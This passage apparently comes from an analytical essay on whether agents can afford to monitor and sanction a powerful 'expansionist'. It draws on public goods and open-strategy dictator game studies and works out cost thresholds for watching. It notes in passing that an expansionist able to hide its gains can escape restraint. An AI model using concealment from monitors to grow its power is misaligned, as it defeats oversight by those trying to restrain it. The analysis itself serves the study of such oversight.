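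Enforcement can also fade when enforcers give up nothing to watch others. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studies players whose written strategies are visible to all. A language model reads two strategies and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or takes it all. Once no defectors are left, players who share only with cooperators earn the same as players who share with everyone. Those who share with everyone can then become more common, which makes defecting more profitable.

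Glass finds that this drift stops if some players also refuse to share with anyone who would share with a defector. But a player in this game gains by refusing to share, at least in that round, whereas an agent that uses up resources to watch an expansionist gets no such reward.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the return on contributions vary with the make-up of the group and reach a more hopeful result. If the return depends only on how many members contribute, punishers are more common in the long run than contributors who never punish, whatever the rate of return, because punishers resist defectors better. But in this model, punishing lowers their earnings only when they meet a defector, and earnings have only a weak influence on which strategies people copy.

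Adding a fixed loss from watching to their formula gives the largest such loss punishers could bear. Suppose groups of five form within a population of 100, contributing takes 1 unit, and each fine takes 0.01 units from the punisher and 0.1 from the defector. Punishers then keep their lead only if watching takes less than about 0.06 units a game. That limit is six times what a fine takes from the punisher, so the result can hold with some watching, but it is only 6% of a contribution, which may be far too little to watch a powerful expansionist.

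Watching can also fail to reveal what the expansionist has done. In Ambrus and Greiner's (2011) long public goods games, harsher punishment raised both contributions and net earnings when players could observe contributions perfectly. When they could not, an ordinary option to punish lowered net earnings even in the long run, and a very severe one only brought earnings back to about the level without punishment. If an expansionist can hide its gains, agents that try to restrain it might therefore lose resources without restraining it effectively.

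Sharing the work of watching would considerably reduce how far the watchers fall behind. If nine equal agents split a task that takes 1% of one agent's holdings each period, each gives up about 0.11 percentage points of growth. An expansionist growing at 5% would then gain about 4% on them over 35 periods, compared with 40% on a lone watcher. An agent that stopped contributing would gain a similarly small amount on the others, so an expected sanction of slightly more than 0.1% of its holdings each period would remove its advantage.
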